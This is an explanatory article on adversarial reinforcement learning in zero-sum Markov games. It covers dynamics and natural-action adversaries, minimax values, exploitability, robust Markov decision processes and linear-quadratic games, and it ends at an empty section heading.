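# Adversarial policies in zero-sum Markov games: attacking reinforcement learning agents through an opponent's ordinary actions or through the environment's dynamics

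## Zero-sum Markov games and the two kinds of adversary

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. An agent that does well in its training conditions may still fail badly outside them. To find such failures, or to train the agent to avoid them, researchers add an adversary, a second learning agent that earns reward when the first one fails. They have built two kinds of adversary, which differ in what they can do to the agent.

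In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot, called a hopper, to hop forward while a second neural network pushed on its foot. The second network chose the force at every time step and gained exactly the reward that the hopper lost. The force represents differences between the simulator and reality, such as a slippery floor or a heavier leg, rather than the actions of another agent in the simulated world.

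In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used a game between two simulated humanoids, in which the runner wins if it reaches a finish line and the blocker wins if the runner does not. They kept an already trained runner fixed and trained a new blocker specifically to beat it. The new blocker won most games. Like any blocker, it could only move its own joints, and it could not apply remote forces or access the runner's sensors.

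The hopper is a *protagonist*, an agent being trained to be robust, and its opponent is a *dynamics adversary*, which alters how the environment responds. The runner is a *victim*, a trained agent whose policy is fixed. Its opponent is a *natural-action adversary*, which plays as one of the players and can take only that player's legal actions. The policy this adversary learns is called an *adversarial policy*. Both experiments can be described as two-player zero-sum Markov games.

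### From one player to two

With a single agent, the problem is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, which describes everything that affects what happens next. For the hopper, the state is a list of eleven numbers, including the angles and velocities of its joints. The agent picks an action $a$, which for the hopper is the effort at each of three joints. The environment then gives the agent a reward and moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for picking actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In the experiments with robots, the policy is a neural network.

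The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of all its rewards with later ones weighted less. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.35.

A Markov game adds a second player with its own set of actions. It consists of a set of states $S$, action sets $A$ and $B$, a joint transition function $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$, a reward function for each player, and the discount. The next state now depends on what both players do. In the zero-sum case one player's reward is the negative of the other's, so a single function $R(s, a, b)$ is enough. If the first player follows policy $\pi$ and the second follows $\nu$, the first player's expected return is

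$$J(\pi, \nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right].$$

The first player tries to make $J$ large and the second tries to make it small.

Shapley (1953) introduced the zero-sum Markov game in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman (1994) applied it to learning agents in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Until then, the mathematics of learning agents had treated every other agent as a fixed part of the environment. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from this formulation. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) does too, but reverses the signs, so a controller minimises a cost and a disturbance maximises it.

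The zero-sum assumption leaves out cooperation altogether, as Littman conceded. It suits football and sumo wrestling, where one side's win is the other's defeat, much better than driving, where both cars lose in a collision. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task, where it relies on others to do their part. A successful attack would then be weak evidence about the victim's quality. For the hopper, the zero-sum assumption is a modelling choice that lets a designer plan for the worst case by treating friction as if it were an opponent trying to make the robot fail.

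### Best response, minimax value, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

A one-player problem always has a policy that does at least as well as every other from every state, but a game generally doesn't, because a policy's performance depends on the opponent. Littman followed game theory in judging each policy by how well it does against its worst-case opponent.

That opponent is the *best response*, the policy that does as well as possible against a given fixed policy. For a first player who follows $\pi$ it is

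$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi) = \arg\min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu).$$

The *minimax value* $v^*$ is the return that the first player can guarantee itself whatever the other player does:

$$v^* = \max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu) = \min_{\nu} \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \nu).$$

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the second replies to it; on the right, the order is reversed. The two sides are equal when both players may randomise. Randomising matters in rock, paper, scissors because a player who always makes the same choice loses every round to an opponent who plays the choice that beats it. A player who picks each of the three with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent, so the minimax value of the game is 0.

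A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies $(\pi^*, \nu^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing alone:

$$J(\pi, \nu^*) \le J(\pi^*, \nu^*) \le J(\pi^*, \nu) \quad \text{for all } \pi, \nu.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, the first player's return is $v^*$ at every Nash equilibrium, and any of that player's equilibrium policies achieves at least $v^*$ against any opponent.

Shapley's theorem is that a value exists when states and actions are finite in number and every step carries some chance of ending the game. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, sets out the proof, which doubles as a method of calculation. Begin with any guess $V(s')$ at the value of each state. For each state $s$, draw up a table with a row for every action of one player and a column for every action of the other, and enter in each cell the immediate payoff plus the expected value of the state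 that follows. Each table is now a one-shot game like rock, paper, scissors, with a solution that linear programming can find, and that solution becomes the new guess for the state. In Littman's version, with a discount in place of the chance of stopping, one round of this is

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{p} \min_{b} \sum_{a} p(a)\left[R(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\right],$$

where $p$ ranges over the probability mixtures of the first player's actions. If the game stops at each step with probability at least $q$, then each round shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of guesses to at most $1-q$ times its former size. All guesses therefore converge on one set of values, and a player who uses the solution of each state's table whenever that state comes up plays optimally in the whole game. The discount does the same work, because $\gamma$ can stand for the probability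 that play continues.

None of this transfers directly to a humanoid with continuous joint angles, because the theorem needs finite sets. Pinto and colleagues also point out that the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of actions, so they trained two neural networks against each other instead. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) warned in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* that an equilibrium might not exist if each player uses a single network rather than randomising over several. They also showed on very small examples that gradient methods can converge to points that are not equilibria. Training a robot against an adversary therefore does not guarantee that it reaches its minimax value.

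*Exploitability* measures the shortfall. It is how far a policy's return falls below the minimax value when the policy meets its best response:

$$e(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu).$$

Always playing rock has exploitability 1, and the even mixture has exploitability 0. Since $v^*$ is usually unknown, many papers score a pair of policies and add up the shortfalls of both players. The unknown value then cancels, as Abe and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, show, and what remains is

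$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \nu) - \min_{\nu'} J(\pi, \nu').$$

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides this sum by the number of players, so values from different papers may differ by a factor of two.

Match results cannot replace exploitability as a measure because they can be non-transitive, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. But exploitability is a coarse measure of skill. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the maximum exploitability, since a best response beats either every time. They suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs to find the winning line.

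### Freezing one player

Finding an equilibrium means solving for two policies at once. Finding a best response is much easier, because a player whose policy stays fixed is, from the other side, just part of the environment. Suppose that the victim is the first player, with a frozen policy $\pi_v$. In state $s$ the attacker chooses $b$, and the victim's action comes from $\pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$ whatever the attacker's intentions are. Averaging over the victim's possible actions gives the attacker a transition function of its own,

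$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_{a} \pi_v(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

and a reward function of its own,

$$R_\alpha(s, b) = -\sum_{a} \pi_v(a \mid s)\, R(s, a, b).$$

The tuple $(S, B, T_\alpha, R_\alpha, \gamma)$ is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the victim is no longer a separate player, and its optimal policy is the best response to the victim. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for that policy. Gleave and colleagues add that even an attacker that knows the physics perfectly has to learn by playing, because $T_\alpha$ contains the victim's policy, which the attacker cannot inspect. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) uses the same reduction for an attacker and a detector in a road network.

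In a one-player problem, the attacker does not need to randomise, because every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that picks one action per state. Randomising helps only against an opponent that can adapt to the attacker's policy. If the victim has a memory, as several of the networks that Gleave and colleagues attacked did, that memory is part of the state. An attacker who cannot read it sees only part of the state and faces a harder problem than the one the formulas describe.

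In 1994, Littman trained four policies to play a two-player football game on a four-by-five grid. Two used ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the return that follows each action and takes no separate account of the opponent's move. The other two used his variant, minimax-Q, which assumes the worst opposing move. He then froze all four and trained a "challenger" against each. The Q-learning policy that had trained against another learner looked strongest at first. It won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-written program, against which the minimax policies roughly broke even. But it won no games against its challenger. Ordinary Q-learning settles on deterministic play, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. The minimax policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, still short of the 50% that an optimal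 policy would secure.

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because training may stop short of the true best response. Timbers and colleagues measured the gap in games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Against a learned policy, their neural-network attacker recovered 97% of the exact figure in Liar's Dice and 93% in Leduc poker, a simplified poker game. In a much larger poker game, it recovered only 69% against a very simple victim, a player that always calls. Nobody can compute the exact figure for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has around $10^{160}$ decision points. A successful attack therefore proves that the victim has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker fell short of the best response.

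The victim must stay fixed. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. An agent that keeps learning is not safe either, since Littman observed that an opponent could lead it to learn a poor policy and then exploit it.

### What each adversary controls

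| | Dynamics adversary | Natural-action adversary |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Forces on a body, physical parameters such as friction, or a share in the agent's own actions | One player's ordinary actions |
| What limits it | A bound that the experimenter chooses | The rules of the game |
| When it acts | Mostly during training, while the protagonist learns | Mostly after training, against a frozen victim |
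| Main purpose | Hardening | Attack, or a test before release |

Formally, a push on the foot and a step by the blocker are both an action $b$ in the same game, and they differ only in the set $B$ from which the action comes. Pinto and colleagues wrote of giving their adversary "super-powers", abilities that the robot lacks, and they set its strength by capping the force. With a cap of zero the method reduces to ordinary training, and with too high a cap the robot cannot do its task at all and learns nothing useful. Kamalaruban and colleagues used the third form of control in the table, a share in the agent's actions. If the agent chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $a'$, the robot carries out $(1-\delta)a + \delta a'$, with $\delta = 0.1$ in their experiments.

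Modeling the adversary as a disturbance to the environment's dynamics is attractive because a disturbance can represent many kinds of problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) follows control engineering in treating mismatched models, noisy sensors and changes in the surroundings as external disturbances, and so as moves by the adversary. The drawback is that a failure may depend on a sequence of disturbances that would never occur in practice. This is less of a concern with a natural-action adversary, because another player could do whatever it does to the victim. However, a natural-action adversary does not test how the victim handles changes in the environment's dynamics, such as a slippery floor.

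The timing and purpose listed in the table can vary. Pinto and colleagues also tested finished policies with adversarial forces, and Gleave and colleagues retrained victims against the adversarial policies that had beaten them. Some adversaries have features of both kinds. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the adversary generates trajectories for the traffic around a self-driving car. Other drivers might follow such trajectories, but the paper models them as a change to the car's transition dynamics.

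A third attacker, common in the literature on image classifiers, edits the agent's observations. It leaves the state $s$ unchanged but gives the policy a slightly altered version of it, such as a camera image with a little noise in chosen pixels, so the agent chooses an action suited to a situation it is not in. This attacker needs access to the victim's input, which outsiders seldom have. Gleave and colleagues note that a pedestrian can walk into a car's view but cannot make a building disappear from it. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) add in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* that such attacks typically also require access to the victim's internals and a way to find the action that would hurt the victim most at each moment. A blocker can also change what the runner sees, but only by moving, and a force on the hopper's foot changes the foot's actual position.

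### Training methods and access to the victim

Most of the agents and adversaries in this field learn by *policy-gradient* training. The algorithm runs the policy for a batch of episodes, then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to better returns than expected more probable. Pinto and colleagues used TRPO and Gleave and colleagues used PPO, two variants that keep each update small. To train two players, Pinto and colleagues froze the adversary's policy while the protagonist learned, then froze the protagonist's while the adversary learned, and repeated the cycle. If the adversary never changed, the protagonist would learn to cope only with that one adversary.

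*Self-play* is training an agent against current or past copies of itself. It supplies opponents of about the right strength without anyone having to program them. The runner and blocker learned through a process of this kind, each playing against randomly chosen older versions of the other. The weakness of self-play is that the agent meets only opponents similar to those the process has already produced.

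Finally, attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the victim. With *black-box* access, the attacker can play as many games as it likes but sees only the victim's actions. The new blocker learned this way. With *grey-box* access, the attacker can also query the victim's network on any input, including positions that have not arisen in play. The attacker of Timbers and colleagues did this when it searched ahead, querying the victim's policy for future moves.

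*White-box* access means that the attacker can read the victim's weights and activations. Casper and colleagues gave their adversary the victim's action probabilities, value estimate and internal activations from the same time step. They note that developers normally have this access and outside attackers normally do not, which makes it more useful for testing a system than for attacking one. The labels vary between papers. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) uses "grey-box" for an attacker that can train against a fixed victim but cannot inspect its weights, which is black-box access as defined here.

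## What theory guarantees against each adversary

A robot has to get through one of two doors while an opponent blocks one of them. It gets through with probability 0.9 if its door is free and 0.3 if the opponent is blocking it. It can also crawl, which succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever the opponent does. The robot and the opponent choose at the same time, and the robot's reward is 1 if it gets through and 0 if it doesn't.

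| Robot's choice | Opponent blocks left | Opponent blocks right |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Right door | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Crawl | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the robot chooses a door by tossing a coin, it passes with probability 0.6 whichever door the opponent blocks. No policy guarantees more, because an opponent who also tosses a coin limits the robot's chance of passing to 0.6 through either door and 0.5 by crawling. The minimax value of this game is therefore 0.6.

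### What an equilibrium policy guarantees

Longer games consist of many such tables, one for each state, and Shapley's recursion solves them together to give every state $s$ a minimax value $V^*(s)$. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) proves that each player can secure this value. A player who uses the solution of the current table and plays optimally from the next state on secures at least the table's value. The opponent can do the same, so neither can guarantee more.

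A player who uses each table's solution gets an expected return of at least $V^*(s)$ from every state $s$. This holds even against an opponent who remembers the whole game, because neither player can gain from memory (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2025, *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*). The guarantee applies only to the average return, and the robot at the doors still fails four times in ten. The strategy is also cautious. If the opponent always blocked the left door, a robot that went right would pass with probability 0.9, while the coin-tossing robot would still pass with probability 0.6.

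The robot also has to randomise. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, observes that random choices can be hard to justify to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments. A robot that must behave predictably can guarantee only 0.5, by crawling. Practice against one fixed blocker would not teach it to choose a door at random, because it would learn to use the other door. A single deterministic adversary may therefore not be enough for training.

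The guarantee covers only what the game allows the opponent to do, because the minimum in the definition of $v^*$ runs over mixtures of the actions in $B$. If someone pours oil on the floor, the numbers in the table change, and the robot is no longer guaranteed 0.6.

In practice, a computer stops the recursion before it reaches the exact values. Badger and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let $\psi$ be the largest change that one more round would make to the value of any state. If both players use the solutions of the current tables, neither can gain more than

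$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\psi$$

by changing policy alone. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $\psi$ is 198. Even if another round would change no value by more than 0.001, a player might still gain almost 0.2.

Shapley's recursion is slow, but the obvious shortcuts can fail. If the robot and its opponent take turns playing a best response to each other, the robot goes to the left door, the opponent blocks it, the robot switches to the right door, the opponent follows, and the cycle never ends. Filar and Tolwinski published a fast method in 1991 with a proof that it always reached an equilibrium. Badger and colleagues found small games in which that method loops endlessly, and showed that it can also stop at an arbitrarily bad policy. Their own method converges, and in their tests it was several orders of magnitude faster than other methods with that guarantee.

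All these methods use the game's exact transition function. Neural networks that learn from samples have less information, and alternating training can be unstable even in simple linear systems. Self-play doesn't ensure robustness either, since it has produced superhuman Go programs that still lose to an opponent trained against them.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The theory of dynamics adversaries grew out of a concern about bad data. A planner estimates transition probabilities from past records and computes the best policy for the estimate. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, warned that small errors in the estimate can make that policy perform much worse. They replaced the single transition rule with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$, which contains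 every rule that the planner wants to allow for, and looked for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, T).$$

This is a *robust Markov decision process*. The literature calls the imaginary player who picks the worst rule "nature".

A common uncertainty set contains all rules within some distance of a nominal rule. Suppose a robot slips on 10% of its steps under the nominal rule, and the probabilities may change by 0.2 in total. Nature can then raise the slip rate to 20%, because adding 0.1 to the probability of a slip also subtracts 0.1 from the probability of a safe step.

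Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use past observations to set the size of $\mathcal{U}$. They construct a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, say 95%, and compute the policy with the best worst case over that region. With at least 95% confidence, the policy does no worse in reality than its calculated worst case. This guarantee requires the true rule to lie inside $\mathcal{U}$, just as Shapley's requires the opponent to choose from $B$.

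Iyengar gave nature a separate set of distributions $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ for every state and action. In a discounted problem the values then satisfy

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

This resembles Shapley's recursion, except that nature chooses after the protagonist's action. The protagonist gains nothing by randomising, so a deterministic policy is enough. Iyengar found that, for several natural families of sets, the calculation takes only modestly more work than one without uncertainty.

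The equation depends on an assumption called *rectangularity*, which means that nature's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in other states. In an *sa-rectangular* set, nature chooses separately for every pair of state and action. In an *s-rectangular* set, it makes one choice for each state, which must cover every action the protagonist might take there. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, match s-rectangular sets to games in which both players move at once, and sa-rectangular sets to games in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying.

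In the door example, this distinction changes the best policy. If the opponent blocks the left door with probability $q$, the robot's chances are $0.9 - 0.6q$ on the left and $0.3 + 0.6q$ on the right. These always add up to 1.2, so choosing a door by coin toss gives the robot a 0.6 chance for any $q$. An sa-rectangular set that contains every possible blocker must also contain the rule under which both doors give 0.3, although no opponent can block both doors at once. Against such a set, the coin toss guarantees only 0.3, and the best policy is to crawl. Crawling lowers the robot's guaranteed chance against a real opponent by 0.1.

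Physical uncertainty is often not rectangular. A floor's friction may be unknown, but it is usually much the same from one step to the next, whereas a rectangular set lets it vary independently from state to state. A model with a single unknown friction would be more realistic, but finding the best policy against a general non-rectangular set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient for every case. A planner who wants an efficient exact solution therefore often uses a rectangular set that is larger than the real uncertainty. According to Grand-Clément and Vieille, non-rectangular models also have no counterpart among stochastic games.

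Optimizing for the worst case can make an agent excessively cautious. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. On open ground an agent can recover from a strong disturbance, but the same disturbance on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. In the paper's grid world, the policy with the best worst-case performance over a large uncertainty set avoided the path to the goal.

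They remedy this by limiting the adversary's strength in each state. They compare the best return available without an attack to the best under the worst attack, and require that a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap rem ​ain achievable. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent in the grid world reached the goal while still accounting for the uncertainty.

### Opponents as changes to the dynamics

From the robot's side, an opponent with a fixed policy is part of the environment. Suppose that the opponent picks action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $q(b \mid s)$. The robot then faces the transition rule

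$$T'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} q(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

This is the same averaging that turned a frozen victim into an environment for its attacker, but with the roles reversed. Rewards that depend on $b$ are averaged the same way.

Every such policy $q$ induces one rule $T'$, and these rules form an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_{\text{opp}}$. The set is s-rectangular because the opponent can choose a different mixture in each state but must choose before seeing the robot's action. Grand-Clément and Vieille note that any finite stochastic game yields an s-rectangular robust Markov decision process, and *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) describes these processes as a generalisation of two-player zero-sum games. A natural-action adversary is thus a dynamics adversary restricted to the rules that legal actions can produce.

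*Beyond discounted returns* (2023) translates in the other direction, turning an sa-rectangular problem into a game. It adds an extra step after each of the protagonist's actions, in which a second player picks the distribution of the next state. If the uncertainty set is a polyhedron, the second player needs only its finitely many corners as actions. The result is formally an ordinary game, but the second player's moves, such as changing the friction under a robot's foot, may not be available to anyone in the real task.

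The translation leaves out opponents' ability to change their behaviour during the game, because nature's rule in a robust Markov decision process is fixed from the start. This restriction makes no difference if the protagonist's actions depend only on the current state, since the best response to such a policy is itself a fixed policy. It can matter a great deal if the protagonist's behaviour changes over time.

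The Big Match is a standard example in game theory. In every round, the opponent lays down a coin and the player guesses which side is up. If the player guesses tails, they score one point if correct and nothing if wrong, and play continues either way. The first guess of heads determines all later scores. If it is correct, the player scores one point in every round from then on, and if it is wrong, the player never scores again.

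Grand-Clément and Vieille consider a player who picks heads or tails at random in the first round and repeats that guess in every later round. Suppose the opponent shows heads with a fixed probability $h$. With probability one half, the player always guesses heads and averages $h$ points per round; otherwise, the player always guesses tails and averages $1-h$. The overall average is one half for any $h$.

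An opponent that can change its choice between rounds does far better by showing tails in the first round and heads in every later round. A player who starts with heads scores nothing, and one who starts with tails scores a single point. Over a long game, the player's average score falls almost to zero, although the same policy was safe against every fixed transition rule.

### Does hardening against disturbances cover opponents?

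If opponents are a special case of dynamics adversaries, a robot hardened against disturbances might seem safe against opponents as well. That is true under one condition. If the disturbance set $\mathcal{U}$ contains all of $\mathcal{U}_{\text{opp}}$, then for every policy $\pi$

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, T) \;\le\; \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}_{\text{opp}}} J(\pi, T),$$

so whatever return the robot can guarantee against disturbances, it can also guarantee against an opponent with a fixed policy. Once $\mathcal{U}$ leaves out a rule that some opponent can produce, the robot has no guarantee against that opponent.

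Suppose the floor at the doors may be slippery, which lowers the chance of passing through either door by 0.2 but doesn't affect crawling. A designer prepares the robot only for slippery floors, with no opponent blocking the doors. The worst-case chance of success is now 0.7 for each door and 0.5 for crawling, so always going left is optimal and guarantees 0.7. Because this preparation gives the robot no reason to vary its choice of door, an opponent can block the left door and reduce the robot's chance to 0.3 on a dry floor and 0.1 on a slippery one.

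The same gap exists between training against pushes on a robot's joints and facing an adversarial blocker in the humanoid game of Gleave and colleagues. The state of that game has two parts, the runner's body $x$ and the blocker's body $y$. An adversary that pushes on the runner's joints changes how $x$ evolves, while the blocker's joints still follow the ordinary training policy. That policy may react to a stumbling runner, but nothing leads it to fold the blocker into a strange posture. An adversarial policy controls $y$ directly and can adopt postures that the runner has never encountered. Stronger pushes don't help, because they still act on $x$. The hopper of Pinto and colleagues had no second body in its state, so its training could not prepare it for one.

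The designer could instead assume that the adversary can block a door and make the floor slippery at the same time. The door probabilities fall to 0.1 and 0.7 whenever the adversary makes the floor slippery. The guarantees of the three simplest policies change as follows.

| Policy | Worst case with blocking only | Worst case with blocking and a slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0.3 | 0.1 |
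| Toss a coin between the doors | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Crawl | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Crawling is now the best policy, with a guarantee of 0.5. The crawling robot gives up 0.1 if the floor is never slippery, but the coin-tossing robot gets only 0.4 if it is.

The choice between them depends on how often the floor is slippery, which neither game specifies. Suppose it is slippery on a fraction $w$ of attempts, regardless of what the players do. The coin-tossing robot then passes with probability $0.6 - 0.2w$, which is more often than the crawler when $w$ is below one half. A designer who expects slippery floors to be rare should prefer the coin toss, unless a single failure on such a floor would be especially serious.

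### What an attack proves

In the game with blocking only, the robot that always goes left has an exploitability of $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$. A trained attacker $\hat{\nu}$ gives only a lower bound on this figure:

$$v^* - J(\pi, \hat{\nu}) \;\le\; e(\pi).$$

An attacker that always blocks the left door reveals the robot's full exploitability of 0.3. One that blocks at random lets the robot through with probability 0.6, which gives a lower bound of 0. If training goes badly wrong and the attacker always blocks the right door, the robot passes with probability 0.9 and the bound is $-0.3$, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. The robot is equally exploitable in all three cases, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the robot is hard to exploit.

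The bound also requires the minimax value $v^*$. In a symmetric game such as Littman's grid football, an optimal policy wins half its games, so the victim is exploitable if an attacker wins more than half. A contest between a runner and a blocker is not symmetric, so a blocker might win most games partly because blocking is easier.

Testers can avoid the problem by attacking both sides, so that $v^*$ cancels. If they train $\hat{\nu}$ against the runner's policy $\pi$ and $\hat{\pi}$ against the blocker's policy $\nu$, the difference $J(\hat{\pi}, \nu) - J(\pi, \hat{\nu})$ is a lower bound on the sum of the two policies' exploitabilities. Both methods estimate returns by averaging over a limited number of games, so the bounds hold only up to sampling error.

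To show that a policy is safe, a tester needs an upper bound on how much an adversary can gain against it. This requires either an exact best response or an error bound like the one for Shapley's recursion, and the tester needs to know the game's transition function to compute either.

Exploitability also depends on what the adversary can do. The coin-tossing robot's exploitability is 0 if the adversary can only block, and 0.1 if it can also make the floor slippery. For the crawling robot, the figures are reversed. An adversary that can only block could attack the coin-tossing robot indefinitely without discovering its trouble with slippery floors.

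### Games with both an opponent and uncertain dynamics

In October 2026, Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, set out a theory for learning in games that contain both adversaries. The first player maximises a single payoff, and the opponent and nature both minimise it. Episodes last a fixed number of steps, with no discount. At step $h$, the entry in a state's table for the actions $a$ and $b$ is

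$$Q_h(s,a,b) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(s,a,b)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[R(s,a,b) + V_{h+1}(s')\right],$$

and $V_h(s)$ is the minimax value of that table. Each cell thus already assumes the worst dynamics for its pair of actions. If nature can make the floor slippery at the doors, the door entries become 0.1 and 0.7, crawling stays at 0.5, and the value is 0.5 as before. When the uncertainty set shrinks to the nominal rule, Shapley's kind of recursion returns.

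The recursion for zero-sum games requires a single payoff. Suppose instead that the robot and the opponent each prepared for the floor that would be worst for them. The robot would plan for a slippery floor and the opponent for a dry one. If both tossed coins, the robot would expect to pass with probability 0.4, while the opponent would expect it to pass with probability 0.6. One side's expected gain would no longer equal the other's expected loss, so the recursion would not apply. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies games of this type, in which every player has its own uncertainty set. It therefore works outside the zero-sum framework and aims for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

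Zhou and Wei's algorithm collects data under the nominal dynamics and calculates the worst case. In most episodes it plays its current pair of policies. In the rest, it replaces one player's policy with an approximate best response, so that the data also cover what a deviating player would do. In the most favourable cases, the total shortfall from the robust minimax value over $K$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

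The proof assumes, among other things, that worst-case play leads only to situations that the collected data cover reasonably well. This assumption matters especially for adversarial policies, because it fails if a blocker's strange posture never comes up while the algorithm gathers data.

A small shortfall also does not show that the learned policy is hard to exploit, as Zhou and Wei stress, because they measure the return of two policies that learned together. If, at the doors with a dry floor, the robot always goes left while its training partner tosses a coin to choose which door to block, the robot passes with probability 0.6. This is exactly the minimax value, so the shortfall is zero. The robot's exploitability is still 0.3, as an opponent that always blocks the left door would show.

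The experiments are small and show the same tension. In the main comparison, over ten paired runs, the robust method averaged a return of 0.239 in deployment, against 0.230 for the baseline. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.0007 to 0.0182, and with a second setting of the method the interval included zero. A version that never used best responses had the highest return, 0.288. But its average gap, an approximate measure of how much the players could still gain by deviating, was about nine times that of the robust method, though it varied widely between runs.

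## Exact analysis of adversarial training in linear systems

A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so it is impossible to write out one of Shapley's tables for every state. Games with continuous states can still be solved exactly in some cases where the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the cost is quadratic. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used such games to examine the training scheme of Pinto and colleagues, in which the protagonist and a dynamics adversary take turns learning. They found that the scheme can make a stable system unstable even when both players follow exact gradients.

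### The linear quadratic game

The state $x$ changes according to

$$x' = Ax + Bu + Cw,$$

where $x'$ is the next state, $u$ is the action of the protagonist, which control engineers call the controller, and $w$ is the adversary's disturbance. At every step the controller pays, and the adversary gains,

$$x^\top Q x + u^\top R_u u - w^\top R_w w.$$

The first term penalises distance from the target state of zero, and the second penalises the controller's effort. The third penalises the adversary for its own effort. Without that penalty, and with no cap on the force, the adversary could do unlimited damage. Future costs are not discounted, and $J$ now stands for the total cost, which the controller tries to keep small.

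In one dimension, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are ordinary numbers. Let the controller play $u = -Kx$ and the adversary $w = -Lx$, so that each policy is also a single number. Every step then multiplies the state by $A - BK - CL$. If this multiplier lies between $-1$ and $1$, the state shrinks towards zero and the system is stable. If its size exceeds 1, the state grows without limit. For a stable system that starts at $x = 1$, the costs form a geometric series with the sum

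$$J(K, L) = \frac{Q + R_u K^2 - R_w L^2}{1 - (A - BK - CL)^2}.$$

Systems with many joints need matrices, but the solution has the same form. If the game has a unique saddle point, a pair of fixed linear policies attains it, a result cited in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019). Restricting the players to linear policies therefore does not exclude this equilibrium. The equilibrium controller also withstands nonlinear disturbances, so $w$ can represent the error in a linear model of a nonlinear robot.

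Without an adversary, the game reduces to the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. Its cost rises to infinity as the controller approaches instability, so a learner that reduces the cost in small steps never makes the system unstable. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that many robust control problems lack this barrier. In the game, the barrier can vanish because the adversary's effort enters the cost with a minus sign.

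### H-infinity control

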